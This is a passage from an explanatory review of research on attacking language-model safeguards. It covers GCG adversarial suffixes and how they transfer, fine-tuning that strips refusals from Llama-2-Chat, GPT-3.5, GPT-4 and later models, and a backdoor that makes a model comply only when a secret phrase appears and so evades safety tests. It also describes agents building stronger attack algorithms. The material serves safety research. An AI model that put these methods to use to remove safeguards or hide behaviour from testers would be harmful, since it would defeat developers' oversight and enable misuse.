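The experiments began with the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used. The mean increase was zero on Llama-2-Chat 7B, and also on Gemma 7B and the newer of two Starling models, both of which had preference-based safety training. Some suffixes did transfer to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B, which had no such training.

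Meade and colleagues then made suffixes on the preference-trained models, to see whether models that are harder to attack would give stronger suffixes. But no suffix made on another model worked consistently on either of the two Llama-2-Chat sizes they tested, even when it was made on one size and tried on the other.

Suffixes failed to transfer between the two sizes partly because GCG often failed on the 13B model to begin with. The three suffixes made directly on that model raised its attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of them had drawn no harmful answer by the end of the 24 hours. When the search targeted both sizes together, two of the three suffixes worked on neither. A suffix that fails on the model it was made on is weak evidence about transfer, so the results from 7B to 13B are more informative because GCG did find working suffixes on the 7B model.

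### Preference training and imitation

In the second half of the replication, Meade and colleagues examined why some models resisted GCG better than others. They divided their models into two groups. The first group, which includes Llama-2-Chat, was trained on human or AI preferences between answers. The second group learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, often taken from a stronger chat model.

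To compare the two kinds of training more directly, Meade and colleagues built an imitation of Llama-2-Chat 7B by fine-tuning the 7B base model on the chat model's answers to user messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On five sets of unsafe requests, the imitation gave harmful answers 0.2 percent of the time on average and the original 0.0 percent, so the two would have scored almost the same on a standard safety test.

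GCG reached a high success rate on the imitation within its first few steps, while progress on the original was slow and varied greatly from run to run. Two other versions of the base model, which Meade and colleagues fine-tuned on published safety examples, were also easy to break. Suffixes found on the imitation-trained models also worked on new requests from other test sets, including requests on subjects the search had never covered. A model can therefore learn when to refuse without becoming much harder to attack, so its refusal rate on plain requests is a poor guide to its robustness.

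This experiment does not prove that preference training made Llama-2-Chat more robust. Meta's safety training differed from the imitation training in other ways, including its large number of provocative prompts and its repeated rounds of red-teaming. The two approaches also overlapped, since Llama-2-Chat 7B had learned partly by imitating the 70B model. And OpenChat 3.5 resisted some transferred suffixes without preference-based safety training. Llama-2-Chat's extra robustness could come from reinforcement learning, the adversarial prompts or the amount of training.

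### Why the two results are compatible

Meade and colleagues wrote that their results did not conflict with the earlier ones, although the earlier paper's title calls the attacks universal and transferable and theirs says they are not universal. They reproduced the transfer from Vicuna and Guanaco to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They accepted that suffixes which transfer to preference-trained models may exist, but disputed that GCG finds them reliably.

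The two groups were measuring different things. Zou and colleagues showed what the attack could achieve, and therefore reported the best suffix or counted a success if any of several worked. Meade and colleagues averaged over three independent searches, which shows what a single run is likely to produce. The difference is large even when nobody transfers anything. Meade and colleagues repeated the original experiment with one suffix for 25 requests, using the original phrase-matching judge, and tested it on 100 unseen requests to the same model:

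| Model | Zou and colleagues, one suffix | Replication, best of three | Replication, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 84 percent | 59.7 percent | 38.0 percent |
| Vicuna 7B | 98 percent | 93.3 percent | 75.8 percent |

The standard deviation across the three suffixes for Llama-2-Chat was about 20 percentage points. With so much variation, the original 84 percent could be genuine and still poorly predict what someone else would get. The replication's average is also uncertain, because it had only three runs and a different random choice of requests.

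Later work with far more suffixes confirms that their effectiveness varies widely. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20 and 60 percent. A sample of three suffixes from this collection could easily miss all the strong ones.

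Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, including Llama-2-Chat 7B, by running GCG from 100 random starting points for each of 100 requests. On Llama-2-Chat 7B and Vicuna 13B, successes were concentrated in certain requests and certain suffixes. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes transferred to other requests most easily on Qwen2.5 3B and least easily on Llama 3.2 1B.

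Transfer between models was also uneven. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. This pattern would not have predicted the success of Zou and colleagues, who had tested transfer from lightly trained models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The link between Vicuna and ChatGPT may have mattered more there.

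Transfer to Llama-2-Chat is still unlikely. Meade and colleagues produced 63 suffixes from 21 models and model combinations, and saw almost no transfer to the 7B version from any source that did not include it. Suffixes that transfer to it must be rare, at least among those that a standard GCG search finds in a day. This hardly matters to someone who has the weights, since a direct attack on Llama-2-Chat 7B works fairly often, but it matters a good deal for claims about closed models that are based on successful direct attacks on open ones.

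### Gradient search on later open models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, soon ran GCG on it and on two much smaller models. They used AdvBench and a set of harmful programming requests, with GPT-4o as the judge:

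| Model | AdvBench | Programming requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 62.6 percent | 66.1 percent |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.9 percent | 63.4 percent |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.0 percent | 12.3 percent |

Tan and colleagues concluded that GCG becomes less effective as models grow. Their three models are too few to establish this, especially since they come from three developers and only one, gpt-oss-20b, reasons before answering. The affirmative opening that GCG optimizes for may also suit gpt-oss-20b less well, because the model normally begins with its reasoning. *HarmBench* had found no such decline with size within model families.

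The low figures also reflect a smaller search. To save computing time, Tan and colleagues used 100 candidates a step for 200 steps, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a twelfth of the original number. The 4 percent figure is therefore better evidence about what GCG does with a small search than about the most it could do. The choice of judge also had a large effect. On AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5 0.5B, the success rate was 93.3 percent when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 31 percentage points higher than when judged by GPT-4o.

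Shared suffixes have also had mixed results on newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026) tested one suffix made for 25 harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was about 0.28, both on those requests and on new ones. The scores were only 0.049 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.026 for Qwen2.5 32B.

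In that test, the Qwen models complied but wrote about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent this failure by restating the request in the target. The loss rewards only the opening of the answer, so the search can make a model agree without making it answer the harmful request. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases would have counted these answers as successful attacks.

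A low success rate can also have a technical cause. Researchers often run large models in quantized form, with weights stored at lower precision to save memory. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), which introduces a rival attack, reports that GCG became far less effective on quantized models, possibly because the rounding made the gradients less accurate. This could make a large model look more robust than it is when experimenters lack the memory to run it at full precision.

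By 2025, some leading researchers no longer recommended gradient search as the main test of a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere called current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable". Nasr and Carlini had both worked on the original GCG paper. The team generally preferred methods that rewrite the prompt as ordinary text, and noted that skilled people routinely outperformed the automated attacks. Gradient search still succeeded 96 percent of the time against one of the 12 defences in the study, so surviving it is necessary but not sufficient to show that a defence works.

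AI systems have since improved the search algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents 33 existing attack methods, mostly GCG and its descendants, and asked them to write better ones. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a given safety policy, so other systems can use it as a filter. The attack had to make it label a dangerous request as safe. On 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method succeeded 47.5 percent of the time. Two independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that succeeded 75 and 80 percent of the time.

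These figures are not comparable with the 4 percent on gpt-oss-20b because the target here was a classifier that returns a verdict. The attacker had to force only a short, fixed output, not harmful text. The figures still show that tests with published methods had understated how vulnerable the target model was to an attacker with its weights. The agents mostly combined and tuned known ideas, which suggests that people could already have made much of this improvement.

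Some of the new algorithms also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it processes. The best of them made the model obey such instructions in all 50 test cases, compared with 82 percent for the best existing method after tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models, including a 7B Llama 2. The researchers used the weights of Meta-SecAlign-70B to generate new suffixes rather than reusing earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how an attacker without those weights would fare.

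In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of discrete tokens by changing the numbers into which a model converts each token, instead of the tokens themselves. This requires access to the model's weights. After ten gradient steps, the attack succeeded on 49.3 percent of HarmBench requests to a 7B Llama 2, 72.1 percent to Qwen2.5 3B and 35.6 percent to Qwen3 4B. Llama 2, from 2023, falls between the 2024 and 2025 Qwen models, so resistance on this test did not steadily rise or fall with release date.

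*Claudini* also helps to separate the difficulty of the search from the strength of a model's refusals by testing how well each algorithm can make a model produce ten random tokens. Models have no reason to refuse such a string, so the remaining loss depends on how well the algorithm searches. One of the two best new algorithms cut the average loss from GCG's 7.62 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 3.55 to 0.77 on Llama 3 8B. On Llama 2 7B, its average loss was 4.49, slightly worse than the original GCG's 4.15, and a tuned version of GCG did best with 3.05. A researcher who had tested the new algorithm only on Llama 2 would have concluded that it was no improvement.

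## Removing refusals by fine-tuning on harmful examples

GCG searches for an input that makes the model comply, without changing its weights. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and in October 2023 three research groups reported that a little fine-tuning removed most or nearly all of Llama-2-Chat's refusals. The fine-tuned models answered plainly worded harmful requests without an adversarial suffix and stayed about as capable as before.

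### The training objective

Each training example has a system prompt $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the model should learn to give. In harmful fine-tuning, the message is a harmful request and the answer complies with it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the objective for $m$ examples as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

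where $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes to the released weights $\theta$. This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. Meta used the same kind of training to teach the model its first refusals.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat on ten harmful examples minimises a loss summed over those ten alone, so the roughly 0.1 million safety samples that Meta used do not outweigh them. Meta's samples affect the result only through the starting weights. Nothing in the objective penalises losing that effect, because the objective lacks the penalty term used in Meta's reinforcement learning.

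Harmful examples also produce a strong training signal. A safety-trained model gives the first words of a compliant answer a very low probability $p$. The gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to the model's raw score for the desired token is $p-1$, which is close to $-1$ when $p$ is small and shrinks to zero as training raises $p$ toward 1. The first updates therefore act mostly on the tendency to refuse.

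This explains how a model learns to answer the ten requests in the training set, but not why it then answers hundreds of others. Most likely, the model acquired the knowledge and fluency to answer in pretraining, and safety training mostly taught it when to refuse. If the same tendency to refuse covers many kinds of request, weakening it for ten requests also weakens it for the others. Qi and colleagues concluded that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Later experiments on the first words of the answer and on the model's activations, both covered below, support this view.

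### The same data on an open and a closed model

Qi and colleagues ran the same experiment on Llama-2-Chat 7B and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. They wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and made sure that none of them appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, using the policy, the request and a rating guide. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

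| Harmful training examples | Llama-2-Chat 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 10 | 50.0 percent | 88.8 percent |
| 50 | 80.3 percent | 87.0 percent |
| 100 | 80.0 percent | 91.8 percent |

Fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat on ten harmful examples took only five updates to the weights. Using the same examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

Testing only Llama-2-Chat 7B would have led a researcher to underestimate how vulnerable GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, was to this fine-tuning. After training on ten examples, Llama-2-Chat 7B gave harmful answers to about half of the requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for nearly nine in ten. With 100 examples, the gap fell from 39 percentage points to 12. Each model was fine-tuned separately, so the GPT-3.5 Turbo result replicates the attack rather than showing that it transfers between models.

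The gap does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's safety training was weaker. Qi and colleagues followed Meta's published recipe for fine-tuning Llama 2, whereas OpenAI controlled every setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo except the number of passes over the data. Different settings might have narrowed the gap. The measure also excludes answers that scored 3 or 4, which a small model may write more often. The average score for Llama-2-Chat 7B after fine-tuning on ten examples was 3.58, up from 1.06.

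Both models also stopped refusing most harmful requests after training on a few examples that contained nothing overtly harmful, so a provider cannot rely only on screening customers' data for harmful content.

### Shadow Alignment

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, reached a similar result on a wider range of open models. They trained eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions with answers, which took about an hour on one GPU. They then asked 200 new questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects that they had kept out of the training data. A program first sorted out the obvious refusals, and the researchers checked the remaining answers by hand. These are the results for six of the models:

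| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.0 percent | 98.5 percent |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.0 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Vicuna 13B | 8.0 percent | 98.5 percent |
| InternLM 7B | 14.0 percent | 99.0 percent |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 19.0 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 25.5 percent | 99.0 percent |

Llama-2-Chat was the safest model in the table before fine-tuning, but its advantage disappeared afterward. Meta's more thorough safety training had made it harder to attack with GCG than Vicuna, but gave no visible protection against fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Using fewer examples might still have revealed a difference between the models, since rates this close to 100 percent are too high to show one. Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples only for Llama-2-Chat 13B, where 50 were enough for a rate of 93 percent.

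Fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples gave 98.5 percent in this experiment and 80.0 percent in the one by Qi and colleagues. The two groups used different training data, test requests and judges, so the numbers do not show which training set did more damage.

The retrained model also gave harmful answers in other languages and in longer conversations, although its training data consisted of single questions in English. When Yang and colleagues translated the test questions, the retrained Llama-2-Chat 13B gave harmful answers to 98.5 percent of them in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French, compared with fewer than 20 percent in each language for the original model. In 28 of 30 longer conversations, the retrained model was still giving unsafe answers in the second exchange.

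The retrained models kept their general abilities. The average score on six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading went from 55.8 to 55.1 for Llama-2-Chat 13B and from 47.2 to 47.3 for the 7B model. Many jailbreak prompts, by contrast, can make a model comply but write worse answers.

### The 70B model on one chip

Neither group had retrained the largest Llama-2-Chat model, which needs at least two large chips just to run in the usual format. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that one chip was enough to retrain it.

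They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to make fine-tuning cheaper. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r is a small number. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For example, an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix $W$ has 64 million entries, but with $r=10$, $A$ and $B$ together have only 160,000. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

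Lermen and colleagues also quantized the fixed weights to 8 bits each, which cut the memory needed for the 70B model to between 70 and 80 gigabytes. They spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training data.

The retrained 70B model refused 5 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, about 1 percent. The researchers found AdvBench too limited, so they wrote a second set of 783 requests. The original model refused 95 percent of these and the retrained one 0.6 percent. The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge (0.63, up from 0.62), and on HellaSwag, a common-sense test (0.83, up from 0.82).

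The researchers detected refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases, so these rates are weak evidence of how good the answers were. A person also read the 70B model's responses to the second test set. The researchers published a few sample answers but withheld the weights, the training data and the exact method to limit misuse.

With a simple jailbreak that changed only the prompt, the original models still refused between 35 and 55 percent of the AdvBench requests, while the retrained 7B and 70B models refused none under the same conditions.

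### Llama 3 and later open models

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) repeated the exercise on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. Volkov was a colleague of Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Removing the refusals of Llama 3 8B took five minutes on one A100 chip and cost less than 50 cents. The 70B model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods reduced these times to about one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model. Scores on standard multiple-choice tests fell very little.

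Volkov estimated that the computing time needed to remove a model's safety training had fallen from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Most of this reduction came from general improvements in fine-tuning, which developers had made for ordinary customers. The training produces an adapter file under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to train it. Volkov judged the quality of the harmful answers only by eye and left proper measurement to later work.

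Newer open models are no more resistant. *GRP-Obliteration* (2026) reports that very little further training removed the safety behaviour of fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters while largely preserving their usefulness. The models included versions of gpt-oss, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen. The 2023 finding on Llama-2-Chat has therefore held up across several developers, model designs and generations, much better than the transfer of GCG suffixes did.

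### Fine-tuning services for closed models

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the provider can inspect the data, refuse the job, test the resulting model or withdraw it later, so it was unclear whether findings from open models would apply to closed ones.

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest test on GPT-4, which was part of a red-teaming project with OpenAI. The researchers trained GPT-4 on 340 examples, with answers written by a weaker open model, a version of Llama 2 70B without refusals. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 6.8 percent of 59 test requests before training and 94.9 percent afterwards. The first figure amounts to four answers, one of which was tax advice. The researchers put the total cost at under $245. GPT-4's MMLU score barely changed, from 0.820 to 0.813.

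Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem, and the company began to filter some harmful prompts out of training data. Their own examples still passed the filter when they published. A month later, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues found in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) that the filter blocked the harmful datasets they submitted for GPT-4. Harmless datasets passed, but fine-tuning on one of them raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 on the five-point scale.

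A provider can also test the fine-tuned model, but a customer who expects the test can prepare for it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. The fine-tuned model gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to 4.2 percent of test requests without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8 percent. The rate rose to 63.3 percent when the researchers added the phrase, so a standard safety test would have missed most of the problem.

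By 2025, providers still had not stopped fine-tuning from removing refusals. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o), Google (Gemini 1.5 and 2.0) and Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service). OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, while Google's service for businesses did not. The researchers, most of them at the non-profit FAR.AI, combined harmful examples with jailbreak prompts so that the model learned to obey the jailbreak. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automatic scoring tool, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

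All the main models came close to the maximum score under the strongest version of this method. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone had given a score of only about 0.35, so the simpler 2023 approach would have made the model look much safer than it was. General knowledge, again measured with MMLU, held up in three of the four OpenAI models checked but fell in GPT-4.1 mini. In several cases, newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. Murphy and colleagues argued that releasing any model that outsiders can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no refusals.

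OpenAI has since been phasing out its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027, and OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, eight days later. The timetable gives no reason for the change, so it is not evidence that safety research persuaded the company. According to an April reply in the developer forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), OpenAI's public documentation did not list the GPT-5 family as available for fine-tuning.

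OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Researchers can still repeat the Llama-2-Chat half of the 2023 comparison on the original files, but not the closed-model half.

### The debate over releasing weights

In June 2023, before any of these experiments appeared, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta to question the release of its first LLaMA model's weights. Meta had meant the model only for approved researchers, but it had spread online within days. According to Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023), in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, the senators objected that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight".

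Llama 2 came up at the AI Insight Forum on 13 September 2023, where Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave opening remarks that Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). Confino (2023) reported in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that the meeting was closed-door. Outsiders know about the exchange over Llama 2 only from people who attended.

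Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, reportedly told the meeting that engineers had got Llama 2 to give detailed instructions for making anthrax as a weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube, which Harris denied. One senator remembered the exchange as a rare moment that caught people's attention, while Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* (2024) reports that the audience laughed at Harris. Neither account includes an expert assessment of whether the instructions would have worked.

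The fine-tuning papers came out the following month. They measured how easily people could get past Meta's safeguards, which was one part of Harris's claim, but did not test whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon. Lermen and colleagues stressed that a developer cannot recall published weights, and urged companies to assess the risks of fine-tuning before any release. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, supported open release and called for better protection, such as filtering harmful text out of the training data.

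Regulatory proposals at the time, including a framework backed by Blumenthal, relied on licences and on tests before deployment. Qi and colleagues argued that such tests are weak evidence about a model that customers can alter afterwards, whether it is an open model or a closed one with a fine-tuning service. They accepted that closed providers have more ways to respond. They also raised the unsettled question of who should be liable for harm if one company trains a model to refuse and another removes the refusals, by accident or on purpose.

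In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Hugging Face had taken down one model whose makers advertised it for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Some of the labels refer to methods that edit the model directly instead of fine-tuning it.

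### Whether the model knows anything dangerous

Zuckerberg's answer to Harris relied on the still common argument that removing refusals adds danger only if the model has dangerous information that people could not easily get elsewhere. A model that has never learned how to culture a pathogen cannot explain how to do it, even without refusals. It may instead produce a confident answer full of errors, which many judges would still count as a successful attack.

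The argument was fairly strong for Llama 2 and biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of the steps towards such a weapon, but only incompletely and unreliably (Hendrix, *Transcript: Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*, 2023). He expected that systems might be able to supply all the missing steps within two or three years. Lermen and colleagues also accepted that current models had limited potential for misuse, and based their warning on future ones.

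The argument is weaker for other kinds of harm. A person who wants to send thousands of fraudulent messages or harass someone needs a model that complies and writes fluently more than one with rare knowledge, and Llama-2-Chat could already write fluently. The argument also applies only to one model at one time. Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, once every fine-tuned model complies with almost anything, the main question is how capable it is of causing harm. Their judge could not measure this because it did not check whether the instructions the models gave were correct.

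### Testing the fine-tuned version before release

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to measure what a determined attacker could do with the company's gpt-oss-120b. They pointed out that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, although such an attacker would not use that version. They therefore took the attacker's role, assuming technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

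The team first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, using web browsing for biology and a programming environment for cyberattacks. This second step goes beyond the experiments on Llama-2-Chat, which reduced refusals but were not meant to teach the model anything new.

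On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human experts. Someone who tested only the released model could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge. The retrained model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss-120b with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained model did worse than o3 on cybersecurity and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by one point on the remaining test. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5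 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Before the release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also examined whether the release would advance open models' abilities in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well. Because OpenAI had not retrained the other models in the same way, the comparison probably understated what they could do and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

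OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining text and roughly halving several biology datasets. These measures seem to have had little effect. After the team removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in this way.

This kind of test is clearly better than measuring refusals alone, but the company that wants to release the model also chooses the fields, the attacker's budget and the threshold. A result below the threshold covers only the dangers tested. In December 2026, *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* reported results for the same gpt-oss-120b working as an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. With its refusals suppressed by a method explained in a later section, the model completed up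 to 73 percent of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. Across the four open model families in the study, refusal rates fell from 29–85 percent to 0–3 percent, while the models largely kept their hazardous knowledge and their skill with tools.

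## Loss of refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, and attempts to prevent it

Most people who fine-tune a chat model want it to do a job better, such as summarising documents or answering customers, and are not trying to remove its refusals. In the third experiment of their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues tested whether ordinary training data could weaken refusals anyway. It weakened them in both Llama-2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though much less than harmful examples had.

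### One pass over harmless data

Qi and colleagues used three public datasets commonly used to make models better at following instructions. Alpaca has about 50,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, and Dolly is a similar collection. LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images, so for this dataset they attached an image encoder to Llama-2-Chat 7B. They trained each model on the data once, using the officially recommended settings for Llama-2-Chat 7B. The table gives the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score on the same test requests as before.

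| Training data | Llama-2-Chat 7B, before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3 percent | 16.1 percent | 5.5 percent | 31.8 percent |
| Dolly | 0.6 percent | 12.1 percent | 4.5 percent | 23.9 percent |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0 percent | 18.8 percent | not tested | not tested |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers used in both training and testing.

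The loss of refusals varied by subject. After fine-tuning on any of the datasets, both models answered requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more readily than most others. Qi and colleagues suggested that the original safety data might have covered these subjects less well. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model on only a few kinds of request could therefore miss most of the change.

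The "harmless" data may also have contained some harmful material. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, ran the Llama Guard classifier over the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an image-reading model built on Vicuna, then retrained the model without the 247 examples flagged as unsafe. On 200 unsafe questions, the original Vicuna 7B failed to refuse 9.5 percent, LLaVA 26.5 percent, and LLaVA retrained on the cleaned data 22.5 percent. For the 13B models, the figures were 5.5, 10 and 6.5 percent. Unless the classifier missed many harmful examples, they accounted for most of the loss of refusals in the 13B model but only a small part in the 7B model.

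### Learning rate and batch size

Fine-tuning proceeds in small updates. In its simplest form, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,u_i)\big)$$

where $B$ is the batch size, the number of examples that the program averages over, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. A higher learning rate makes each step longer. A smaller batch makes each step noisier and also means more steps per pass. With 50,000 examples, a batch of 128 gives about 390 updates and a batch of 16 gives more than 3,000.

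When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to two and a half times the recommended value and reduced the batch size, Llama-2-Chat 7B generally gave more harmful answers. More passes over the data did not increase harmful answers as steadily, probably because an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-Chat 7B for much longer on the same data, making five passes through Alpaca in batches of 5, or about 50,000 updates. The average harmfulness score reached 2.25 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.79 in the 2023 experiment. The model answered 86.7 percent of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, which counted as compliance. The average score of 2.25 suggests that many of those answers were not very harmful, so the phrase count probably exaggerates the loss of refusals.

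Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, went further, arguing that poor training choices, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, often cause the problem. They lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 16 percent by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also recommends a lower learning rate as a simple precaution. In that study, even harmless examples selected because they weaken safety did less damage when the learning rate was low.

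### Forgetting

Training settings affect how much a model changes, but they do not explain why harmless data changes its refusals. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations without testing them. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network can lose an earlier skill when it trains on something else. As with the harmful examples, the training objective includes nothing to preserve the earlier safety training.

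Heavy fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals, so this explanation is incomplete. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on five tasks of turning structured data into sentences, using four times the learning rate of the Alpaca experiment. The model learned the tasks well, and its harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) stayed between 0.03 and 0.06, about where it had started.

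But when the researchers then fine-tuned these models on 1,000 harmful examples, the score rose to between 0.55 and 0.75, compared with 0.47 for a model without the earlier training. Refusals can apparently become easier to remove before a standard safety test detects any change.

Safety training may survive fine-tuning, so "forgetting" may also be the wrong word for the loss of refusals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined how a model's loss on harmful content varies as its weights change. The pattern was much the same before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that the safety behaviour had shifted to less influential parts of the weights and could be restored.

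### Conflict between answering and refusing

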